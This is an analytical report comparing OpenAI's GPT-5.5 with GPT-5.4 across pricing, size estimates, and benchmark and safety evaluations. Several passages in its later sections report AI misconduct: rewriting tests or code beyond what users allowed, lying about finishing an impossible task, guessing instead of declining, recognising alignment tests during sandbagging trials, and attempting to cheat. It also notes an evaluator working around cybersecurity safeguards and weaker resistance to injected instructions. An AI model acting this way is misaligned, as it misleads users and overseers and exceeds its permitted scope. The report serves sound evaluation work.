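GPT-5.5 costs developers $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, exactly twice as much as GPT-5.4. One would expect a doubled price if Spud were bigger and so cost more to run. Forum analysts also compared these prices with Anthropic's. Claude Opus 4.7 cost $5 and $25 at the time and Mythos $25 and $125, so they placed GPT-5.5 in the same size class as Opus and well below Mythos. OpenAI has not published the model's size, so the analysts had to assume that both companies charge similar prices for models of similar size.

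OpenAI's prices are only loosely connected to the base model. Developers who can wait get GPT-5.5 at half the standard rate, which equals GPT-5.4's full price, while those who want priority pay two and a half times the standard rate. GPT-5.5 Pro uses the same underlying model and costs $30 per million input tokens and $180 per million output tokens. OpenAI therefore sells the same weights for between $2.50 and $30 per million input tokens. The input price also rose by 43% from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.4, apparently without a new base model, though the longer context window may explain that increase.

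OpenAI would have had reasons to charge more for a model of the same size. It was short of computing power, and a higher price limits demand. OpenAI also says that GPT-5.5 needs fewer tokens for the same work in Codex, so customers might accept a higher price per token. GPT-5.5's input price is still only a fifteenth of GPT-4.5's, but the analysts who have tried to estimate the two models' sizes think they are about equal. Better hardware could account for much of the price difference. NVIDIA claims that GB200 racks can cut the cost per token to as little as a thirty-fifth of the previous generation's. Even if the real saving is much smaller, comparing prices with a model from early 2025 is a poor way to judge the size of a 2026 model.

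GPT-5.5 produces each token as quickly as GPT-5.4, but this doesn't necessarily count against a new base model. OpenAI's announcement presents the equal speed as an achievement, since "larger, more capable models are often slower to serve." That sentence is the announcement's closest suggestion that GPT-5.5 is larger, though it would also make sense if GPT-5.5 were only more capable.

To write a token, the chips have to read the weights that the token uses. Reading twice as many weights takes twice as long on the same chips, but spreading them over twice as many chips can recover most of that time. Software also affects speed. OpenAI used to split the requests on each chip into a fixed number of chunks to balance the work. Codex analysed weeks of real traffic and wrote rules for splitting the requests more flexibly, which OpenAI says raised the speed by more than 20%. OpenAI can also charge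 more for speed, as it does with Fast mode in Codex, which produces tokens 1.5 times as quickly for 2.5 times the cost.

Equal speed is therefore consistent with a model of the same size on similar hardware, or with a larger one that OpenAI spread over more chips and served more efficiently. The equal speed, the doubled price and OpenAI's remark about larger models together make a moderately larger model the better guess, but they aren't enough to put a number on its size.

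### Guesses at the size

OpenAI did not give GPT-5.5's architecture or number of weights in its launch announcement or in the system card's section on data and training. Forum analysts have tried to estimate the size from the chips OpenAI had, starting with GPT-4.5.

One such estimate assumes 100,000 H100 chips running for four months at 40% of their top speed. Each chip can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at top speed, so the total is roughly 8 × 10²⁶ operations. Training takes about six operations per weight per token. The estimate also assumes that training on 120 tokens per weight makes the best use of the chips, so a model with N weights needs about 6 × N × 120N, or 720N², operations. Setting this equal to 8 × 10²⁶ gives about one trillion weights.

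That number covers only the weights used for any one token. Many modern models are divided into sections, and each token passes through only a few of them. If one-eighth of the model is active at a time, the total is about eight trillion weights. The analyst then supposes that Spud is about as large as GPT-4.5, mainly because of its price and the racks it runs on.

Changing any of these assumptions would change the estimate; doubling the length of the run, for instance, would raise it by about 40%. The method also finds the model size that makes the best use of a given amount of pretraining, whereas Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI weighs that against the cost of running the model afterwards. If OpenAI did so with Spud, the model could be much smaller than eight trillion weights.

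## OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.5 against GPT-5.4

OpenAI's release announcement for GPT-5.5 compares its scores with GPT-5.4's on 25 measures, not counting tests of very long inputs. GPT-5.5 scored higher on 24 and tied on one. The median gain was 2.8 percentage points, and the largest was almost 12. The scores are most directly relevant to two of Brockman's claims, that the model would solve "much harder problems" and that it would understand instructions and context better.

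### Harder problems

The largest gain was on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, where OpenAI reports scores of 73.3% for GPT-5.4 and 85.0% for GPT-5.5. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The model must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 is closer to a real job, because the model has to plan a series of steps at a computer's command line, run programs and change its plan when something fails. GPT-5.5 scored 82.7%, 7.6 points above GPT-5.4's 75.1%. *Introducing GPT‑5.4*, OpenAI's launch post from March, lists a higher score of 77.3% for GPT-5.3-Codex, so GPT-5.5 beat the company's previous best by 5.4 points.

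Expert-SWE is OpenAI's own set of long programming tasks, which take a person an estimated median of 20 hours. GPT-5.5 scored 73.1%, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. Of the tests in the announcement, this one comes closest to testing Brockman's promise about longer work.

On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the score rose from 27.1% to 35.4%. Those percentages match 13 and 17 correct answers out of 48, so the gain is probably four problems. Some of it could be luck or a change in the set-up. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* reported 14.6% for GPT‑5.2 on the same tier in December 2025, and the March post reported 18.8%, a difference of two problems for what OpenAI presents as the same model.

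Scores on other difficult tests hardly changed. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests whether a model can resolve issues reported in real software projects, the score rose from 57.7% to 58.6%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of specialist questions from many academic subjects, GPT-5.4 scored 52.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 52.2% with search and programming tools. Both models scored 81.2% without tools on MMMU Pro, a test of reasoning about images.

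GPT-5.5 reduced failures much more on ARC-AGI-2 than on SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.4 solved 73.3% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and GPT-5.5 solved 85.0%, so the failure rate fell from 26.7% to 15.0%, a relative drop of 44%. On SWE-Bench Pro, the failure rate fell from 42.3% to 41.4%, a relative drop of only 2%.

The share of failures removed is a useful measure because the same gain in points matters more near the top of the scale. Going from 90% to 95% halves the failures, while going from 30% to 35% removes only one in 14. But this measure can understate progress on very hard tests. On FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.5 removed only 11% of the failures but solved about 30% more problems than GPT-5.4, and Brockman had promised new solutions. Both figures are net, since GPT-5.5 may have failed some problems that GPT-5.4 solved.

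The flat result on SWE-Bench Pro may be weak evidence about the model's ability. In a note under its table, OpenAI warns that labs have seen signs of memorisation on this test. A model that saw a fix during training can reproduce it without solving the problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher than GPT-5.5, at 64.3%, so there was still room to improve, but memorisation could have affected that score too.

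OpenAI attaches no such warning to Humanity's Last Exam. Without tools, when the model has to rely on what it knows, GPT-5.5 scored 41.4% and GPT-5.4 scored 39.8%. OpenAI's system card, the safety report on GPT-5.5, shows a similar gain on biochemistry questions about protein structures, chemical reactions and DNA sequences, from 31.0% to 32.3%. A new base model might have helped on these tests by knowing more, so the small gains are a little surprising.

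On the tests where GPT-5.5 improved most, it mostly brought the standard model up to a level that OpenAI could already reach with GPT-5.4 Pro, the March version for the most demanding questions. GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 38.0% on FrontierMath Tier 4, higher than GPT-5.5, and 83.3% on ARC-AGI-2, only slightly lower. From GPT-5.4 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro, the Tier 4 score rose by just 1.6 points, and the score on Humanity's Last Exam with tools fell from 58.7% to 57.2%.

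GPT-5.5 was modestly better than GPT-5.4 at ordinary office work. On GDPval, which covers 44 occupations with tasks such as making sales presentations, accounting spreadsheets and urgent-care schedules, it matched or beat a professional in 84.9% of comparisons, up from 83.0%. On Toolathlon, which includes chores such as downloading homework from emails, marking it and entering the grades in a spreadsheet, it scored 55.6%, up one point. Its four-point gain on FinanceAgent, to 60.0%, mostly reversed an earlier drop, because GPT-5.2 had already scored 59.5%. These results fit Brockman's warning that people whose work didn't need more intelligence might not notice the new model, but they fit less well with his promise to raise the floor.

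OpenAI's test of factual accuracy also suggests that the floor rose slowly. The system card reports that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's on conversations in which users had flagged mistakes. But GPT-5.5's answers contained more claims, so the share of answers with at least one error fell by only 3%. In March, OpenAI had reported an 18% fall in that share between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on similar prompts.

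### Open-ended work

Brockman had also expected Spud to handle more open-ended problems over longer periods. GeneBench tests this in genetics and quantitative biology. The model receives data that may contain errors or hidden confounders (outside factors that distort a result) and must choose suitable statistical methods with little guidance. OpenAI says many of these tasks would take an expert days. GPT-5.5 scored 25.0%, up from 19.0% for GPT-5.4, and the Pro version's score rose from 25.6% to 33.2%. Both versions still failed most of the tasks, but the improvement is substantial.

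OpenAI also reported that an internal version of GPT-5.5, working in a custom harness, found a new proof about Ramsey numbers, which describe, roughly, how large a network must be to guarantee some kind of order in it. The proof passed a check in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. This is close to what Brockman had in mind with his story about the physicist, but OpenAI doesn't say in the announcement whether GPT-5.4 could have found the proof with the same harness.

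The system card's tests on OpenAI's own research problems are less favorable to GPT-5.5. One uses 41 real bugs from the company's experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-5.5 had the highest median score, 50.5%, but OpenAI found no significant improvement over GPT-5.4. In another test, the model has to use old code and logs to find the causes of 20 technical problems, each of which delayed a major project by at least a day. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February, did best with 5.8%. Differences between scores that low could easily be chance, but they show no large improvement on problems that had stumped OpenAI's own teams.

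In OpenAI's most open-ended security test, GPT-5.5 searched for flaws in widely used software, including web browsers, for several days with some supervision and redirection. It produced credible leads but no complete working attack. OpenAI attributed the failure mainly to poor judgement about which leads deserved serious effort and how to turn a crash into something an attacker could use. OpenAI gives no GPT-5.4 result for this test, so the test can't show how much the new model improved.

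### Capability ratings

OpenAI rates its models under its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for capabilities that could cause severe harm. It treats GPT-5.5 as High for biology and chemistry and High for cybersecurity, so extra safeguards apply. GPT-5.4 already had both ratings. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.5 does not reach the next cybersecurity level, Critical, which is for models that can develop working attacks on many well-defended real systems without human help.

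A model can improve without its rating changing because each level covers a wide range of ability. Across 15 scenarios simulating attacks on computer networks, GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once in 14, GPT-5.3-Codex in 12, and GPT-5.4 in 11. OpenAI attributes GPT-5.5's higher score to its persistence.

The biology results are more mixed. GPT-5.5 scored 13.8% on designing DNA sequences to bind particular proteins, compared with 12.8% for GPT-5.4. On picking out the one protein that binds its target from five similar candidates, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, down from 3.5% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.5 had no plausible chance of reaching the High level for AI self-improvement, which it equates with a capable mid-career research engineer.

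### Instructions and limits

The best support for Brockman's claim about instructions comes from Tau2-bench Telecom, a test in which the model handles complicated customer-service requests for a telephone company while GPT-4.1 plays the customer. GPT-5.4 scored 92.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 98.0%, so the failure rate fell from 7.2% to 2.0%.

In March, however, OpenAI had reported a score of 98.9% for GPT-5.4 on this test. The lower April score is for the test's original prompts, which were not adjusted to suit the model. OpenAI doesn't explain in the March post how it had worded the prompts, but adjusted prompts would account for the gap. In a guide to using GPT-5.2, OpenAI (2025) says that small changes in prompts and settings often bring large gains.

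If that explanation is right, GPT-5.4 could already do the job with instructions tailored to it, and GPT-5.5 did almost as well without them. This is close to what Brockman meant when he complained about having to explain things to an AI. However, the test covers only one kind of customer service and uses a simulated customer.

The system card has mixed evidence on how well GPT-5.5 stays within the limits of a request, which is a different skill from understanding the request. OpenAI took records of its staff using coding agents, cut each record off partway through, and had GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 continue from that point. A simulator replaced the real computer systems, and an automated monitor checked what each model did next for misbehaviour.

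GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often than GPT-5.4 in several categories. OpenAI's examples of significant increases were treating existing work as its own, ignoring users' restrictions on what code it could change, and acting when the user had only asked a question. For instance, a model asked why a test is failing might understand the fault but rewrite the test without being asked. Nearly all of the cases were minor, and the rate of serious ones was 0.01% for both models.

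In long sessions where a user's changes were mixed in with the model's, GPT-5.5 perfectly undid only its own work 52% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-5.4. It kept the user's work intact in 57% of cases, only four points more than GPT-5.4. Both models always asked for confirmation before financial transactions, but GPT-5.5 scored 98% on checking before important messages, down from 100%. It was also a little worse at ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the output of connected apps, scoring 96.3% compared with 99.8% for GPT-5.4.

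These results support Brockman's claim that GPT-5.5 needs less explanation, but not a broader claim that it does what people ask and no more. OpenAI's system card for the next model, GPT-5.6, reports that it is more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks.

### Two senses of context

The largest gains in the announcement are for very long inputs. They concern how much text a model can use, whereas Brockman used "context" to mean the situation behind a request.

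The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* describes MRCR as a test of finding and quoting details hidden in very long texts. In the version OpenAI reports, the text contains eight similar passages, known as needles, and the model has to reproduce the right one. On inputs between 512,000 and one million tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 74.0%. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words.

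In Graphwalks, the input is a long list of connections between points in a network. The model has to start at one point, follow the connections outward and name everything it reaches, a task OpenAI labels BFS, for breadth-first search. This is harder than finding a single passage because the relevant facts are scattered through the text and each step depends on the last. At one million tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 9.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 45.4%.

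GPT-5.5 had a large lead over GPT-5.4 on MRCR only for texts longer than 128,000 tokens. It was one or two points ahead on texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, but slightly behind at the three lengths in between: 96.5% against 97.2% for 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, 90.0% against 90.5% for 32,000 to 64,000, and 83.1% against 86.0% for 64,000 to 128,000. The largest of these drops was on texts about as long as an ordinary novel. Most people's requests are much shorter than 128,000 tokens, so they would rarely benefit from the big gains.

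Both models accept about the same amount of text, so OpenAI improved how well the model uses its context window, not the window's size. That can help indirectly with the kind of understanding Brockman described. In his interview with Kantrowitz, Brockman also used "context" for the information an assistant gets from someone's email and calendar. An assistant that can read a year of correspondence has a better chance of working out what "same again" means, provided it also recognises which messages matter. MRCR and Graphwalks don't test that recognition, because their questions specify exactly what to look for.

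### How OpenAI ran and chose the tests

OpenAI ran its GPT models with reasoning effort set to "xhigh", so they could think at length before answering. It introduced this setting with GPT-5.2 for work where quality matters most. The company warns that output from its research environment may differ slightly from ChatGPT's.

Reasoning effort can affect scores more than the choice of model. In the March post, GPT-5.4 scored 98.9% on Tau2-bench Telecom at xhigh effort and 64.3% with reasoning switched off. The April scores therefore measure what the models can do when time and cost hardly matter, and the difference between them may be larger or smaller when a user wants a quick answer.

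Changes to a test can also move a score when the model stays the same. GPT-5.4 scored 67.2% on MCP Atlas, a test of using outside tools, in March and 70.6% in April, after the company Scale AI updated the test. GPT-5.3-Codex went from 64.7% to 74.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a desktop computer, when OpenAI let it see screenshots at their original resolution. GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 on that test by only 3.7 points. Scores within the April tables are safer to compare than scores from different announcements, because OpenAI generally ran both models on the same version of a test.

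Three of the 25 measures are internal to OpenAI: Expert-SWE, a set of investment-banking modeling tasks and a collection of hacking challenges. Outsiders can't rerun these tests or check the scoring, and a company may train its models on work that resembles its own tests. But there is no sign that these tests made GPT-5.5 look unusually good. Its gains on them ranged from 1.2 to 4.6 points, well below its gains on ARC-AGI-2 and Terminal-Bench, which people outside OpenAI created.

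OpenAI's choice of tests probably flattered the model a little. The table at the top of the April announcement has nine tests and leaves out SWE-Bench Pro, which was in the equivalent table in March. It also leaves out Humanity's Last Exam, on which the two models scored almost the same. A science research test from March, on which GPT-5.4 scored 33.0%, isn't in any of the April tables, and two biology tests with gains of about six points are new. OpenAI did print the flat results further down the page. Selection might exaggerate the typical gain, but it is unlikely to explain improvements on so many different tests.

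### Base or post-training

Even perfectly chosen tests couldn't show how much of the improvement came from Spud, because GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 differ in their post-training as well as their base. For example, OpenAI says in the system card that it trained its agents specifically to undo their own changes while protecting the user's work, so the rise from 18% to 52% on that task probably owes a lot to post-training.

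GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 have the same knowledge cutoff, so they probably share a base model. The gains from one to the other give a rough idea of how much a model can improve without a new base. The table compares those gains with the gains from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. For GDPval, a failure is a comparison that the model lost to a professional.

| Test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Failures removed, 5.2 to 5.4 | Failures removed, 5.4 to 5.5 |
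|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 52.9% | 73.3% | 85.0% | 43% | 44% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 62.2% | 75.1% | 82.7% | 34% | 31% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 18.8% | 27.1% | 35.4% | 10% | 11% |
| GDPval | 70.9% | 83.0% | 84.9% | 42% | 11% |
| OSWorld-Verified | 47.3% | 75.0% | 78.7% | 53% | 15% |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 65.8% | 82.7% | 84.4% | 49% | 10% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 45.5% | 52.1% | 52.2% | 12% | 0.2% |
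| SWE-Bench Pro | 55.6% | 57.7% | 58.6% | 5% | 2% |

On the three tests at the top, GPT-5.5 removed about the same share of failures as GPT-5.4 had. On the others, GPT-5.4's improvement was larger, often much larger. OpenAI made the step to GPT-5.5 in about half the time, and some of GPT-5.4's gains reflect changes in the test conditions, such as the sharper screenshots in OSWorld-Verified. Still, these scores alone give no reason to think that GPT-5.5 was the model with the new base.

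Performance on long inputs is the most suggestive exception. On MRCR at 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, the score rose from 29.6% with GPT-5.1 to 77.0% with GPT-5.2, which may also have had a new base. It rose only to 79.3% with GPT-5.4, then to 87.5% with GPT-5.5. The larger gains came where outsiders suspect a change of base, but two gains are too few to establish that a new base was the cause. OpenAI can also train a model on long texts after the main pretraining run, as it presumably did when it gave GPT-5.4 a much larger context window than GPT-5.2.

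A fair test of Spud would give the old and new bases the same post-training and compare the results. That would be expensive, and it might still favour whichever base better suited that training. Testing the finished models with reasoning switched off would be cheaper and would provide some evidence. Because the models would have to answer immediately, their scores would depend more on what they learned in pretraining, though post-training would still affect them. In March, OpenAI published two such comparisons between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, one on customer service and one on reading documents. Its April announcement included none for GPT-5.5.

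## Tests of GPT-5.5 by outside evaluators

Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on models from all the major developers, had access to GPT-5.5 before release and published its results on launch day. The model scored 60 on the company's Intelligence Index, which OpenAI describes as a weighted average of ten tests. Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 57, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*. OpenAI had been tied with them until then, so GPT-5.5 presumably scored about three points higher than GPT-5.4.

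Most of that gain came from two tests. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) lists the largest improvements over GPT-5.4 as 14 points on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, and 7 points on τ²-Bench Telecom, the customer-service test that OpenAI also used. If all ten tests count equally, the other eight rose by only a point or two on average.

The results support OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.5 needs fewer tokens. It used about 40% fewer than GPT-5.4 to complete the index, so the tests cost only about 20% more to run even though the price per token had doubled. GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort matched the score of Opus 4.7 at its maximum setting, and cost roughly $1,200 to run, compared with $4,800 for Opus. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got the same score for about $900.

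### Instructions, long documents and physics

Artificial Analysis ran τ²-Bench Telecom itself and measured a seven-point gain, slightly larger than the 5.2 points OpenAI measured, so OpenAI's choice of prompts can't explain the improvement. This result is the best outside support for Brockman's claim about instructions, though the test is narrow.

IFBench, another test that Artificial Analysis uses, checks whether a model follows exact instructions. The company's launch report gave no IFBench score for GPT-5.5, but it implies that the model didn't rank first and that any gain over GPT-5.4 was no larger than the seven-point gain on τ²-Bench. Even a large gain would have been weak evidence for Brockman's claim, because he was talking about requests that leave most of their meaning unstated.

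On AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, GPT-5.5 trailed at least one other OpenAI model. OpenAI had reported large gains on very long inputs, but its own retrieval test showed no such lead below 128,000 tokens, so the improvement could easily fail to appear in an outside test with shorter documents. AA-LCR also requires reasoning about the text, which is harder than finding a passage.

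GPT-5.5 also scored below another OpenAI model on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems. This is awkward for Brockman's description, because he had illustrated "much harder problems" with a story about a physicist. The other model may have been GPT-5.4 Pro, which had also beaten GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's hardest mathematics test.

GPT-5.5 led on three tests of practical work: Terminal-Bench Hard, APEX-Agents-AA and GDPval-AA. GDPval-AA uses OpenAI's collection of professional tasks but ranks models against one another with Elo ratings, as in chess. GPT-5.5's rating of 1785 was about 30 points above that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7, so on the usual Elo scale it should win about 54% of comparisons between the two. It was about 470 points ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which corresponds to a win rate of about 94%.

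### Knowing more and still guessing

AA-Omniscience has 6,000 expert-level questions on business, law, health, the humanities, science and engineering, and software. GPT-5.5 answered 57% correctly, the highest share Artificial Analysis had recorded. Its "hallucination rate" was 86%, compared with 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Opus 4.7.

*GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* explains that the 86% is a share of only the questions the model failed to answer correctly. It counts those the model answered wrongly instead of declining or getting the answer partly right. GPT-5.5 missed 43 of every 100 questions and gave wrong answers to 37 of those 43.

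The test's main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining, so it can range from −100 to 100. GPT-5.5 got 57% right and 37% wrong, for a score of 20. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 33 and Opus 4.7 scored 26. The same arithmetic gives the approximate results for those two models in the table below. GPT-5.4 scored about 6, 14 points lower than GPT-5.5, and its hallucination rate was only modestly higher, which implies that it got about half the questions right.

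| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Right answers as a share of right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (estimate) | 50 | 44 | 6 | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55 | 22 | 22 | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46 | 20 | 35 | 70% |

(Some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.)

GPT-5.5 therefore gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5.4, which agrees with OpenAI's finding that its individual claims were more often correct. But it gave almost twice as many wrong answers as Opus 4.7, even though it also gave considerably more right ones. Both can happen because knowing facts and recognising what one doesn't know are different abilities. On a 100-question test, a student who knows 57 answers and guesses at nearly all the others will make more mistakes than one who knows 46 and leaves a third of the questions blank.

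Training can encourage guessing. If a model gets one point for answering a practice question correctly and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right still raises its expected score. It is unclear whether this happened with GPT-5.5, but the guessing is at least as likely to come from post-training as from Spud.

The gain in knowledge is better evidence about Spud, because a model learns most of its facts in pretraining. GPT-5.5 also answered 56% correctly at the next lower effort setting, so extra thinking contributed very little. The gain of about seven right answers per 100 is the best sign in any outside test that the new base model had learned more than the old one. OpenAI found a smaller gain (1.6 points) on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, perhaps because many of those questions require reasoning as well as recall. Better text added after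 the main pretraining run could have produced some of the seven-point gain.

For someone delegating work, the guessing matters more. Brockman expected people to hand over jobs without much thought, which is risky with a model that so often guesses instead of declining to answer. But most everyday questions are much easier than the test questions, so the model would be wrong far less often in ordinary use.

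### The size of the step

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, combines results from many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. GPT-5.5 scores 158.7 (90% confidence interval 156.4 to 161.5), and GPT-5.4 scores 156.5 (154.6 to 158.4). The 2.2-point difference is about a ninth of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

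The intervals overlap, so the difference could be smaller or larger than that. It is unlikely to be zero, because many separate tests show a difference in the same direction. The Pro versions differ by 3.2 points, and their intervals also overlap.

The best scores on Epoch's index have risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024. At that pace, one would expect a rise of 1.9 points in the 49 days between the releases of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's improvement was normal for that interval. It gave OpenAI a new top score, but the gain doesn't look like two years of research released at once.

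GPT-5.2 looks more unusual. It scored 3.7 points higher than GPT-5.1, released only 28 days earlier, and their intervals don't overlap. This fits the suspicion that GPT-5.2 also had a new base, though better post-training could have produced the same jump. GPT-5.4, which probably shares a base with GPT-5.2, came out 84 days later and scored another 3.2 points higher, almost exactly the normal pace.

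### How long a task it can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of whether models can handle longer work. It times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and has each model attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which METR predicts the model would succeed half the time.

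METR did not publish a time horizon for GPT-5.5 in the weeks after the model's release. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, as updated on 8 May, lists GPT-5.5 among recent models without one. METR had added GPT-5.4 on 10 April, five weeks after that model came out. METR says it has limited staff and doesn't promise to cover every model, so the missing figure isn't a sign that GPT-5.5 did badly.

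A measurement might not have been conclusive anyway, because METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. For GPT-5.5's successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. That estimate counts the model's attempts to cheat as failures. Counting them as successes raises it above 270 hours. METR doesn't regard any of its figures for the model as robust. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, were describing capabilities relevant to AI R&D as "getting harder to measure".

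The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, produced evidence about longer work, but only in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of AISI's expert-level tasks at least once in five attempts, compared with 71.4% for GPT-5.4. Those percentages match 19 and 15 tasks out of 21, so the lead is probably four tasks, and the margins of error are wide. AISI also simulated an attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, which GPT-5.5 completed in one of ten attempts and GPT-5.4 never completed.

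AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten attempts at the same simulation. With only ten attempts each time, the difference from the earlier result could be due to chance. A newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation of an industrial control system, which GPT-5.5 had failed before its release. AISI cautions that the simulated networks have no active defenders and that the attacker starts with access to them.

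AISI also calculates a time horizon for cybersecurity tasks, using an 80% success rate. In February it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, and both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview substantially exceeded that trend. Even with a tight limit on tokens, GPT-5.5 always succeeded on five of the six tasks that take an expert more than eight hours, and it always solved the sixth once AISI removed the limit. Six tasks are too few for a precise estimate, and AISI could not say whether the two models had started a faster trend. Still, Brockman's prediction about harder problems and longer periods looks right for this kind of work.

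Irregular, a security company, found a similar improvement. On a set of 11 long scenarios, GPT-5.5 solved seven at least once and GPT-5.4 solved five, while the average success rate rose from 9% to 26%. The new model could do a little more than the old one, and much more reliably, but it still failed about three quarters of the time and so needs supervision.

GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on cybersecurity benchmarks at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but the CAISI experts who worked with it directly saw only a marginal increase in ability over GPT-5.3-Codex. In biology, CAISI found no broad increase in capabilities relevant to national security, even compared with a version of GPT-5 that doesn't refuse requests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found GPT-5.5 at or near the top on expert knowledge but not clearly ahead of other released models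 on practical tasks.

### Deception and awareness of tests

Apollo Research tests models for deception, including whether they conceal things that a user or developer would want to know. It found low rates of deception for GPT-5.5, similar to those of earlier models, except on an impossible programming task. GPT-5.5 lied about having completed that task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

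A single test can be unrepresentative, and on typical ChatGPT conversations OpenAI found some rates of deception higher than GPT-5.4's and some lower. Still, the test's result resembles the one from AA-Omniscience, since in both cases the honest response was to admit that the model couldn't do what the user asked. If someone asks for a repair to a program and the necessary file is missing, a report that the repair is finished is worse than no help. Benchmarks made up only of solvable tasks would not reveal this fault, which is one reason OpenAI's capability scores don't fully measure the "floor" that Brockman hoped to raise.

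Apollo also tested for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. In one experiment, Apollo gave GPT-5.5 an incentive to score below 50%, and it scored 99.6%. GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model Apollo had seen pass all of its sandbagging tests.

But in 52% of the samples with the incentive, GPT-5.5 expressed at least moderate suspicion that its alignment was being tested, and in some it explicitly mentioned sandbagging. Without the incentive, the figure was zero. The model may have answered honestly because it recognised the test, so the good result is weak evidence of how it would behave when it doesn't suspect one.

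Across all of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.5 voiced such suspicions in 22.1% of samples, up from 17.3% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.4. Other models show the same tendency. A November 2026 summary in METR's *Notes* describes a comparison of 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a simulated environment looked fake. Apollo nevertheless found no evidence that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic harm from scheming than the earlier models.

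### Access and independence

Outside evaluators improved the evidence about GPT-5.5 mainly by choosing different tests from OpenAI's. Artificial Analysis compared the model with Opus 4.7 on AA-Omniscience, and OpenAI published no similar comparison. Artificial Analysis also keeps the test's questions private, which makes it harder for any company to train a model on the answers. The outside results broadly confirm OpenAI's account of a modest overall improvement with larger gains in customer service and cybersecurity. They also show a clear gain in factual knowledge, and a weakness in admitting failure that OpenAI's launch benchmarks didn't show.

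A benchmark score can overstate how much of a model's work is usable, even when an outside evaluator does the scoring. METR found in March that maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark.

The safety evaluators also depended on OpenAI for access. OpenAI reports the findings of Apollo, Irregular, SecureBio and CAISI in its own system card, mostly in summary. SecureBio had access for eight days, from 2 to 9 April, to versions that differed slightly from the one OpenAI released. AISI spent six hours developing a way around GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, and OpenAI then changed them. OpenAI had set up the version it supplied incorrectly, so AISI couldn't check whether the final safeguards worked.

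SecureBio had a working version of the model the day after Brockman's interview appeared, which is further evidence that pretraining ended well before Altman's memo.

Confidentiality agreements can also limit what outside evaluators publish. METR wrote its report on GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. METR says OpenAI's review did not change the report's conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

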